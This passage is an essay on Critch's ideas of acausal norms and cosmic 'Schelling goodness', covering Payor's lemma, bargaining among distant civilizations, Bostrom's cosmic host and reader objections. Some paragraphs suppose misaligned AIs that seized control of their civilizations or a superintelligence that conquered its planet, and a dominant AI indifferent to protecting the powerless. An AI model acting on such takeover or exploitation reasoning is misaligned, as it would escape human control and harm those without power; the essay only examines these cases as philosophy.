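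One-to-one deals are also inefficient, since a thousand civilizations would need 499,500 of them to cover every pair. Critch suggests that each civilization should instead work out what the whole population of civilizations would value or tolerate. Civilizations could settle on norms this way as well as trades, and support a norm by refusing certain kinds of dealings with those that break it. Critch thinks moral philosophy is the closest human practice to this.

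Critch proposes norms about boundaries as likely candidates for two reasons. First, boundaries are fundamental to the existence and functioning of moral beings, so every participant has some. Second, they are easy to think of. In a reply to a reader, Critch explains that a skin or a fence exists regardless of anyone's opinion of it, which makes it easy to imagine many others reflecting on the same norm.

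Two civilizations that can't reach each other can hardly invade each other, so the norm would mostly govern how each treats those within its reach. Critch's examples include aliens obtaining our consent before they visit Earth. In another example, which applies even without contact, a distant civilization should obtain our consent "in some fashion" before filling our region with copies of itself, which it might do by influencing people here who reason about what it wants.

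Critch leaves a full argument for another occasion. The reasons given so far support the claim that most civilizations would have the concept of a boundary, but not that most would want to respect each other's boundaries. A predator has a skin and knows that its prey has one too, yet it still attacks. The veil-of-ignorance test might give civilizations a reason to respect boundaries, but only if they honour hypothetical agreements.

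### How reasoning about reasoning can end

Suppose civilization A will follow a norm only if it concludes that civilization B will, and B will follow it only if it concludes that A will. A then seems to have to reason about B's reasoning about A, and so on without end.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives a way for computer programs to avoid this. The programs read each other's source code, then play once. Some can cooperate with programs whose code differs from their own, and never cooperate with one that defects. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) describes one of them, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Two FairBots cooperate, and the proof uses Löb's theorem, a result about statements that refer to their own provability.

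A lemma by James Payor gives a shorter route, which *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) puts into words. Let x be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates". The group verifies a statement by proving it logically. Call the group trustworthy if it will in fact cooperate whenever it verifies that it will. The lemma needs one assumption, which is itself provable: if the group verifies that it is trustworthy, it will cooperate. The proof has six steps:

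1. If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy, because it cooperates whether or not it has verified this.
2. So if the group verifies that it cooperates, it can also verify that it is trustworthy.
3. By assumption, if the group verifies that it is trustworthy, it cooperates.
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, if the group verifies that it cooperates, then it does. That is the definition of trustworthy, so the group is trustworthy.
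5. Since step 4 followed by logic alone, the group can verify that it is trustworthy.
6. By the assumption again, the group cooperates.

The lemma states that if we can prove □(□x → x) → x, then we can prove x, where □ means "there is a proof that". Everyone in the group checks a single statement about the whole group, so nobody has to follow an endless chain of thoughts about other people's thoughts.

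*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) applies the lemma to three agents that each check the group's trustworthiness before joining. The proof takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 when it starts by proving Löb's theorem. Critch argues that a civilization can likewise reach a conclusion by reflecting on whether others who reflect on a norm would support it.

### From the proof to boundaries

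The lemma answers the objection that such reasoning must be circular or endless, but it doesn't support boundaries in particular, because x can be anything the group could do. The same six steps work if x is "everyone respects boundaries" or "everyone gives a tenth of its energy to the oldest civilization". A comment on *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) says that being ready to bring x about because you believe in it is harmful if x is bad. An agent therefore has to judge x on other grounds first.

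The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that the members are already disposed to cooperate once they verify that the group is trustworthy. In the discussion of *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a reader asked why any agent would make itself like that. In the reply's example, Alice and Bob have perfect models of each other. Alice should realise that her choice determines what Bob finds when he thinks about her, and cooperate if that would lead him to cooperate too.

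Civilizations that never meet have no such models. They can't read each other's source code and can at best estimate what kinds of minds are common, which gives them probabilities rather than the proofs the lemma requires. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) attempts a version for uncertain beliefs, though its author later stood by only some of the core intuitions. The lemma also allows proofs of any length, but real agents have limited time.

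To get from the lemma to Critch's conjecture, we would still have to show that distant civilizations reason this way, that enough of them meet the assumption, and that they would choose respect for boundaries as their x. They would also need to mean roughly the same thing by it, and even on Earth it is unclear where an AI's boundary lies.

### A bargain without any talks

Civilizations that all want to cooperate still have to settle on terms. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this as a bargaining problem. He shows that the parties can reach the Pareto frontier only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of utilities, and suggests the Nash bargaining solution as a possible focal point for choosing the weights.

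How much civilizations gain from compromise depends on what each believes about the others. Suppose there are two kinds of civilization, and each can spend resources on its own goals or on the other kind's. If the benefit grows with the square root of spending, and each kind thinks half of all civilizations are of the other kind, the Nash solution makes both about 41 per cent better off. If each thinks only a quarter are of the other kind, the gain falls to about 5 per cent. In a version with vast resources and benefits that grow with the logarithm of spending, the gains are about 93 and 30 per cent respectively. A civilization that expects most others to share its goals may therefore have little reason to compromise.

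The Nash solution also needs a disagreement point, but these civilizations never negotiate, so there are no talks to break down. Treutlein has to ask instead what each civilization would do if it didn't take this kind of cooperation into account. The natural answer is that each would pursue its own goals in its own region. This is the Nash equilibrium when each civilization's utility is the sum of separate contributions from all the civilizations.

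Distant civilizations that each pursue their own goals in their own region resemble Critch's default of keeping to your own side, and distance prevents violations more reliably than a barrier would. But a civilization that conquers every weaker neighbour within reach is also pursuing its own goals in its own region, so the default doesn't protect anyone who lives near a strong civilization.

It can also prevent a stable agreement. In one of Treutlein's examples, A and B get 5 each and C gets 15 when all three pursue their separate goals. If A and B instead pursue a goal they share, they get 8 each and C gets 5. C will not accept less than its fallback of 15, and no deal gives C that much while giving A and B 8 each. A and B therefore do better to leave C out. They cross no boundary, since they only stop doing something that happened to benefit C.

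Treutlein proposes a different fallback, which is what each party could get if the others cooperated among themselves in the way worst for that party, but without making threats. In this example, that is 5 for each of the three. He offers this fallback as a way to reach stable agreements, but it doesn't produce one here. The Nash solution from (5, 5, 5) gives A and B 7 each and C 11, and A and B could still get 8 each by cooperating without C.

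Threats could set the fallback instead, as in Nash's 1953 method. In another of Treutlein's examples, two parties would get 3 each in equilibrium, but bargaining from their best threats gives one of them 4.75 and the other 2.5, which is less than the second would have got if both had ignored the possibility of a deal. Treutlein doubts that threats matter much here, because nobody can make explicit threats and rational agents should probably refuse to give in to coercion. He still leaves the choice of disagreement point as an open problem.

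### House rules for the cosmos

Bostrom (2024) reaches a related idea of norms in a different way in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the being or group of beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. This could be advanced civilizations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. He thinks such a host probably exists.

Its members might develop norms by dealing with each other directly, by growing more alike as they advance, or by modelling each other's choices without contact. Bostrom argues that we could have both selfish and moral reasons to follow these norms. For example, if everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it.

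Bostrom does not predict that the norms would concern boundaries. He allows that each civilization might have some resources to use as it likes, but the cosmic order would determine how much. This reverses Critch's account, in which boundaries exist first and others need permission to cross them. A guest who follows the house rules respects the host's boundary, but if the host's domain is the whole cosmos, other civilizations have no domain of their own to fall back on.

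The content of the norms would also depend on who has a say. Bostrom lists several possibilities, including one vote for each civilization, one vote for each unit of energy, and more votes for the powerful. Weak civilizations would have good reason to support a strict rule against taking from neighbours. But if influence followed power, the norm might protect only civilizations that could nearly protect themselves.

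### Would they merge instead?

In a comment on *Acausal normalcy*, Wei Dai asked why we should expect a set of norms at all. Each civilization might work out its ultimate values, write them as a utility function, and merge it with everyone else's. They would then all pursue the combined goal, much as Oesterheld and Treutlein recommend.

Critch replied that merging makes a civilization vulnerable. The civilization has to decide whether to merge, with whom, how far and by what formula. Another party could exaggerate its preferences to gain more influence over the result, and some civilizations might merge with each other against the rest. Critch concluded that parties need rules about boundaries before they can combine their utilities.

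Critch, following Scott Garrabrant, describes multiplying the parties' gains, as Nash does, as more like having a boundary than adding them. Suppose two parties can choose between an outcome where one gains 10 over its fallback and the other gains nothing, and an outcome where each gains 4. Adding the gains favors the first outcome, but multiplying them favors the second, because the product is zero if either party gains nothing. Treutlein similarly prefers a bargaining solution to putting everyone's utilities on a common scale and adding them, since adding can leave a party worse off than if it had not taken part.

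This is a good reply for the parties to the merger, because each needs some protection before it will join, but it doesn't show that they would protect anyone else. Ten civilizations could respect each other's right to refuse, merge on fair terms, and then take over an eleventh. Even the members have no guarantee that the combined utility function they agree to maximise will give weight to their old boundaries.

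### Who would be taking part?

Wei Dai also wondered whether most of the participants would be misaligned AIs. If AI is very dangerous to civilizations like ours, and ours is typical, many others may already have lost control to AIs with goals they never intended. Critch's reply addressed merging but not this concern.

Bostrom can't say which goals misaligned AIs would have. Nearly all of them might have the same goal, or they might compete for resources. People would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, but an AI with a greater appetite for resources might not. Bostrom thinks how much a new AI cooperates may matter more to the host than the AI's goals.

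An AI can still have a boundary in Critch's sense. But an AI that can copy itself onto any suitable computer depends less on any one boundary than an animal does on its skin, so respect for boundaries might not seem like an obvious norm to it. It might also not care about distant regions at all, and then it would gain nothing from restraint there.

Another commenter expected aggressively expansionist civilizations to dominate, because they would acquire most of the resources while others dropped out or lost. If so, a boundary norm would have to appeal to them. Like AIs that keep the peace only among themselves, they might respect each other's boundaries but not those of a civilization that occupies one planet and can't defend it. Embargoes wouldn't help much if the expansionists controlled most of what anyone would want to trade for.

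A reader raised the same worry, asking why aliens would ask before visiting if people can't contribute much to other civilizations. Oesterheld partly answers this by arguing that a superrational agent may help someone who can't return the favour, because its choice is evidence that others, who can help it, will be similarly cooperative. However, he argues that helping provides this evidence only when the recipient is also a superrational cooperator. People who reason this way might therefore benefit, but animals and most of humanity would need some other protection.

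Critch states that acausal normalcy does not solve the problem of AI safety, and strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey acausal norms. These norms are not laws of physics, and humans often break norms that they know well. When a commenter objected that such norms would do little for a civilization as unprepared for AI as ours, Critch agreed.

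## Would any civilization name "stealing is bad" as the obvious answer?

After *Acausal normalcy* appeared, a reader asked for examples of norms that distant civilizations might share. Critch suggested thinking of three everyday norms for each of six kinds of boundary, from cell membranes to national borders, and planned to explain the reasoning later. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch works through one such norm, arguing that if beings from across the cosmos had to call stealing either good or bad, and all were trying to give the same answer, most would say "bad".

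### Guessing what everyone will answer

The Schelling version of a multiple-choice question is the question of which answer would be most common in a given population if each member replied separately and it were common knowledge that everyone was trying to give the most common answer. For example, you might hesitate over whether Asia is big because you don't know what to compare it with, but you would confidently say yes if you had to match the answers of a large crowd.

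In the cosmic version, the population is every plausible kind of intelligent civilization, including those we will never meet. The answer to this version is the cosmic Schelling answer. On moral questions, respondents may say only "good" or "bad". Calling stealing "bad" means only that it counts against a plan, so a respondent who says this could still approve of a starving person taking bread.

Critch's claim is about what real beings would answer if someone asked them about an imagined game in which distant civilizations try to match one another. Critch doesn't claim that distant civilizations really are trying to do this.

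### Why a larger crowd can help

Critch extends the Paris blackout story by adding ten strangers who all want to end up where the largest group goes. Crossing the city is tiring, so people stay home unless they are fairly sure of their guess.

Suppose each person has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the Eiffel Tower and otherwise chooses Notre-Dame. If you go to the tower to meet one other person, you have a 60 per cent chance of finding them. With 11 other people, the chance that most of them choose the tower is about 75 per cent, and with 101 it is about 98 per cent. Someone who needs to be 70 per cent sure would stay at home if meeting one person but go if meeting 11 or 101. Each person also realises that the others are more willing to go, so they expect a larger crowd and can be more confident about where most people will be. Critch calls this feedback the Schelling participation effect,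 and it starts only if one option already stands out.

These figures assume you know which way people lean. If you are only 75 per cent sure that they favour the tower, you can't be more than 75 per cent sure of finding most of them there, however large the crowd. One commenter, who had lived in Paris for most of their life, would have gone to the square in front of Notre-Dame. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the Eiffel Tower when the commenter asked in English and the square when they asked in French. A larger crowd helps only if you know who is in it, and nobody has surveyed the civilizations in the universe.

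### What counts as stealing

Critch defines stealing as violating the resource boundaries of an agent or subsystem without its permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. The victim must also be capable of mutual coordination.

The definition came from Critch's work on boundaries. While trying to describe agents mathematically, Critch noticed that wherever agents persist, there are norms or tendencies to respect their boundaries. "Stealing" was the nearest English word for taking something out of someone else's boundary.

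The condition about expectations means that stable predation and parasitism don't count as stealing, because everyone involved knows what to expect. Critch excludes them to get a norm that more kinds of beings could accept. But suppose A takes half of B's crop every autumn and both plan for it. A crosses B's boundary without consent but upsets nobody's expectations, so A may not be stealing in Critch's sense. A norm against stealing therefore protects B less than a norm of respecting boundaries would.

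### The five steps

Critch's argument runs as follows:

1. Any group with plans and resources needs some of them to stay stable, so most civilizations, weighted by population, will have some norm against stealing.
2. It is hard to imagine a civilization whose main, openly held norm is that stealing is good.
3. Many different minds could easily notice this difference between the two norms.
4. Noticing it leads respondents to expect the same answer from one another, which makes them more confident in giving it.
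5. "Bad" is therefore the cosmic Schelling answer.

In support of the first step, Critch points out that a cell must keep its chemical pathways from interfering with each other, and that computer programs must avoid interfering with one another's memory or risk crashing. The laboratory villages without police fit this too, since theft left many players poor. However, expectations would also be stable if intruders always won contests over territory. The first step therefore supports having some rule about who controls what, but doesn't favour any particular one. Critch accepts this and adds that even a society that holds everything in common needs expectations about access.

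For the second step, Critch argues that a civilization would waste a great deal if each of its parts had to guard its supplies against all the others. The exceptions Critch can think of are civilizations with no separate parts and ones that mean something else by "stealing". This is a convincing argument against unlimited theft, but a civilization might have no view about stealing, or approve of only some kinds, and a choice between "good" and "bad" doesn't allow either answer.

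An obvious objection is that the definition settles the question in advance, because hardly anyone would praise a disruptive violation. Critch partly agrees, since the opening argument has to be simple or few minds would find it. The more interesting claim is that a simple argument becomes widespread agreement when minds reason about one another's reasoning.

That claim is plausible for respondents who are trying to match each other's answers, because with only two options they can agree on whichever has even a slight lead. But Critch counts "bad" as the answer if 50.1 per cent of respondents choose it, so the conclusion could be true even if nearly half of them said "good".

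### When the simple argument misleads

Critch gives an example in which the third step goes wrong. Asked an ordinary moral question, a population answers like this:

| Share of the population | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Good | Simple |
| 20% | Bad | Simple |
| 70% | Good | Complex |

Four-fifths of the population say "good". But someone who can follow only the simple reasons will see twice as much support for "bad" as for "good", and may guess that "bad" is the cosmic Schelling answer.

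Whether you are right depends on what the 70 per cent believe about everyone else. If they expect most respondents to understand the complex reason, they will answer "good". If each thinks the reason is too difficult for the others, they may all answer "bad" even though they privately disagree. Critch leans towards "good" because he assumes that more successful civilizations can understand more.

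A civilization with more time and computing power might know an argument about stealing that has never occurred to us. Critch admits that the five steps don't rule this out. One speculative remedy is a proof by mathematical induction that would cover arguments of every length, but Critch hasn't constructed one.

Other questions lack even a simple starting point. Critch asks whether it is good or bad to punish a man for a loving sexual relationship with another man, and the answer depends on ideas of sex and maleness that come from human biology. Critch guesses that civilizations across the cosmos would call the punishment bad but accepts that the reasoning is more complicated. A commenter similarly suggested that a civilization may need advanced institutions before it can formulate some norms, such as openness to new ideas.

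### Are we only asking ourselves?

We might also be attributing human intuitions to imaginary aliens. Critch guards against this mainly by asking what civilizations need in order to function, instead of what aliens happen to like. Critch also recommends looking for cosmic answers that conflict with our own opinions, since it would be suspicious if every answer matched them.

People still have to decide which civilizations to imagine. Critch suggests starting with your own estimate of what kinds of minds exist, asking what estimate each of those minds would make, and averaging the results. You can then repeat the process with the new estimate. Critch thinks it more likely than not that "stealing is bad" would win at every stage, provided you didn't choose the first estimate to favour either answer.

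A commenter worried that minds which believe only in themselves would take over the average. Suppose such minds make up half of your first estimate, and the other half always estimate that the split is fifty-fifty. The self-absorbed minds then make up 75 per cent of the average after one round and 87.5 per cent after two, and their share approaches 100 per cent. Critch replied that civilizations do better when their members recognise that others exist and are useful. This is a reason to expect few self-absorbed minds at the start, but in this example their rarity would only slow the process. Even from a starting share of 1 per cent, they would eventually dominate if the others always put their share at 1 per cent.

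The cosmic claim would be hard to test by experiment. Researchers have used matching games to find out what people consider appropriate, but people share a history, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Language models' agreement with us would not be independent evidence either, because they learn from human writing.

### Norms that work at every scale

Critch thinks some norms, which he calls scale-invariant, help at every level of organisation. A rule against stealing, for example, can keep order between people, between groups, and between civilizations. Civilizations with useful norms should grow larger, so more of the respondents will come from them.

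The earlier example of a strong and a weak neighbour shows how this could work. The pair produce 10 if the strong one respects the fence and 8 if it raids. Suppose half of all regions are respectful, half are raided, and each region's population is proportional to its output. Respectful regions then have 10 of every 18 respondents, or about 56 per cent. If raiding wasted nothing, they would have only half.

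In the same example, however, the strong neighbour gets 8 by raiding and only 6 by holding back, so raiders gain even though the pair loses. Critch replies to objections of this kind that a benefit to one party at one scale counts for little, because very large civilizations have the most influence on the answer and they depend on cooperation between their parts. But restraint between two groups leads to growth only if they belong to a larger system that does better because of it, and two civilizations that never meet don't form such a system. For this reason, a commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* doubted that Critch had given any reason to call stealing bad when the victim is a civilization we have no causal contact with. The commenter hoped that civilizations would extend norms they had learned by dealing with others nearby.

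### Is stealing from outsiders a different question?

Another commenter argued that a civilization which robs only outsiders would find Critch's question unnatural, because it treats two different acts as one. If we asked about them separately, "stealing from the ingroup is bad" and "stealing from the outgroup is good" might both be obvious answers.

Critch disagrees about the second, arguing that groups are members of something larger, which can flourish through trade or suffer from internal conflict, so theft between groups is like theft within a group, but on a larger scale. A civilization that forbids theft at home could understand this argument even if it kept robbing its neighbours. Critch concedes that outsiders might be the cosmic Schelling answer to the question of whom it is *better* to steal from.

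The commenter later called the argument from scale plausible, but noted that law enforcement is harder between nations than between people. Many civilizations might therefore have strict rules against stealing within a nation but none against stealing from other nations. Their members could still say "bad" in Critch's game if they expected others to reason from the larger scale, but that answer would be less obvious to them than the rule against robbing each other.

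### A civilization that ends its own agents

Wei Dai raised a harder case. People who write software with AI agents regularly stop an agent that has gone wrong and take back its computing resources, and the agents do the same to their own subagents. Wei Dai imagined a whole civilization that works this way, in which countless agents share the goals of a central superintelligence that took over its planet by conquest or forced mergers. Such a civilization might think stealing is good, because asking permission wastes resources, or the question might never come up.

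Wei Dai concluded that "stealing is bad" depends on two features of our situation. The first is that we cannot give everyone the same goals, so people have reasons to steal. The second is that a thief's gains are limited because it can't create loyal agents to make full use of what it takes. A strong neighbour that could create such agents might farm B's land as well as B does. Raiding would then waste nothing, and respectful regions would lose their lead in population.

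Critch asked how often the owner intervenes. If the owner steps in after more than half of an agent's small pieces of text, it may be better to treat the two as one system, with one boundary around both. Another commenter reasoned that the agents have no recognised claim to resources at present, so taking those resources back doesn't make their claims unpredictably hard to defend.

These replies suggest that the imagined civilization does not steal from its own parts in Critch's sense. Wei Dai answered that such a civilization might not find stealing a salient question at all, and that this was his point, not the frequency of intervention. Critch responded that the game gives everyone the same question, so nobody has to think of it unprompted.

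This answers the objection about salience, but the civilization must still choose an answer. It might say "bad" because it expects most respondents to come from societies of separate agents. It has less reason to expect this if planets run by a single mind hold most of the cosmic population. One commenter thought Critch had given such planets too little weight.

### Beings with nothing to offer

A commenter proposed a different cosmic answer, that it is good to exploit sentient beings with no effective power. Critch doubted this, except perhaps where no powerful being is willing to defend the powerless ones. Critch argued that most sentient beings would like some insurance in case they become powerless, so they would want a norm of mercy and expect others to want it too.

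Suppose a being gains 1 unit from exploiting the powerless and would lose 100 units if it were powerless and exploited. It benefits from a general rule against exploitation if it has more than about a 1 per cent chance of becoming powerless. A dominant AI that thinks its own chance is far lower doesn't have this reason to support the rule, although it could still predict that most respondents would support it.

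The commenter replied that Critch's exception covers many beings, since no outside power has stepped in to improve how we behave on Earth. Critch answered that observers of our world, or aliens we meet later, may still judge us, and that a norm can be the obvious answer even if nobody enforces it.

Another commenter listed beings that a norm might or might not cover, including chimpanzees, ants, trees and grass. The commenter thought coordination norms made obvious sense between parties whose power differs by no more than a few orders of magnitude, but wanted a stronger argument for extending them to grass. Critch agreed that grass should get much weaker protection than humans, but insisted that a tiny moral value is not zero.

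Critch's definition of stealing covers only victims capable of mutual coordination, so uprooting grass is not stealing. People can coordinate with one another, but a vastly more capable AI might see little difference between coordinating with us and coordinating with grass. Another cosmic Schelling answer on Critch's list is that permanently excluding humans or AIs as potential partners is bad. Critch deliberately gives no detailed argument for this, hoping readers will reach the same conclusion independently.

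### Knowing the answer and acting on it

Even if Critch is right that any civilization would name "stealing is bad" as the obvious answer, a civilization can recognise a norm without endorsing it, and can endorse it without following it. Critch recalls communities where most people had premarital sex, although everyone would have known to call it "bad" in a survey that rewarded matching answers.

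Critch uses "norm" for any statement that a behaviour is good or bad, whether or not anyone obeys it. Suppose 1 per cent of the cosmos follows a norm that some behaviour is good, and the rest has no norm about it. If it is easy to see that the behaviour helps civilizations, "good" could still be the cosmic Schelling answer.

The answer is therefore poor evidence of how a civilization behaves. A raider and a peaceful farmer could both say "bad", so B can't tell from A's reply whether to expect a raid. Critch thinks invasions probably do happen even though civilizations across the cosmos would call them bad, and he tentatively favours putting some resources into defending Earth.

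Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the web forum LessWrong, asked why anyone should take the cosmic answer into account. Habryka would rather act on an overall moral judgement, which sometimes means following an obvious shared norm and sometimes doesn't. Habryka also suspected that if we asked the cosmos whether to follow our own morality or the cosmic Schelling answer, it would tell us to follow our own, because the argument for that is simpler.

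Critch agrees that acting on an overall judgement sounds reasonable, but thinks cosmic norms should be among the things considered. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch gives three practical reasons. An agent that follows simple, widely acceptable norms can cooperate with more partners and avoids the continuing harm of hostile relations. Following these norms also helps Earth look like a promising partner to other civilizations.

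The first two reasons apply to an agent that needs partners or has enemies who can hurt it, and the third applies only if someone is watching. All three depend on how the agent behaves, because an agent that steals would not reassure its victims by agreeing that stealing is bad. Critch suspects that cosmic norms would be easier to build into AI than arbitrary ones, but has not argued for this.
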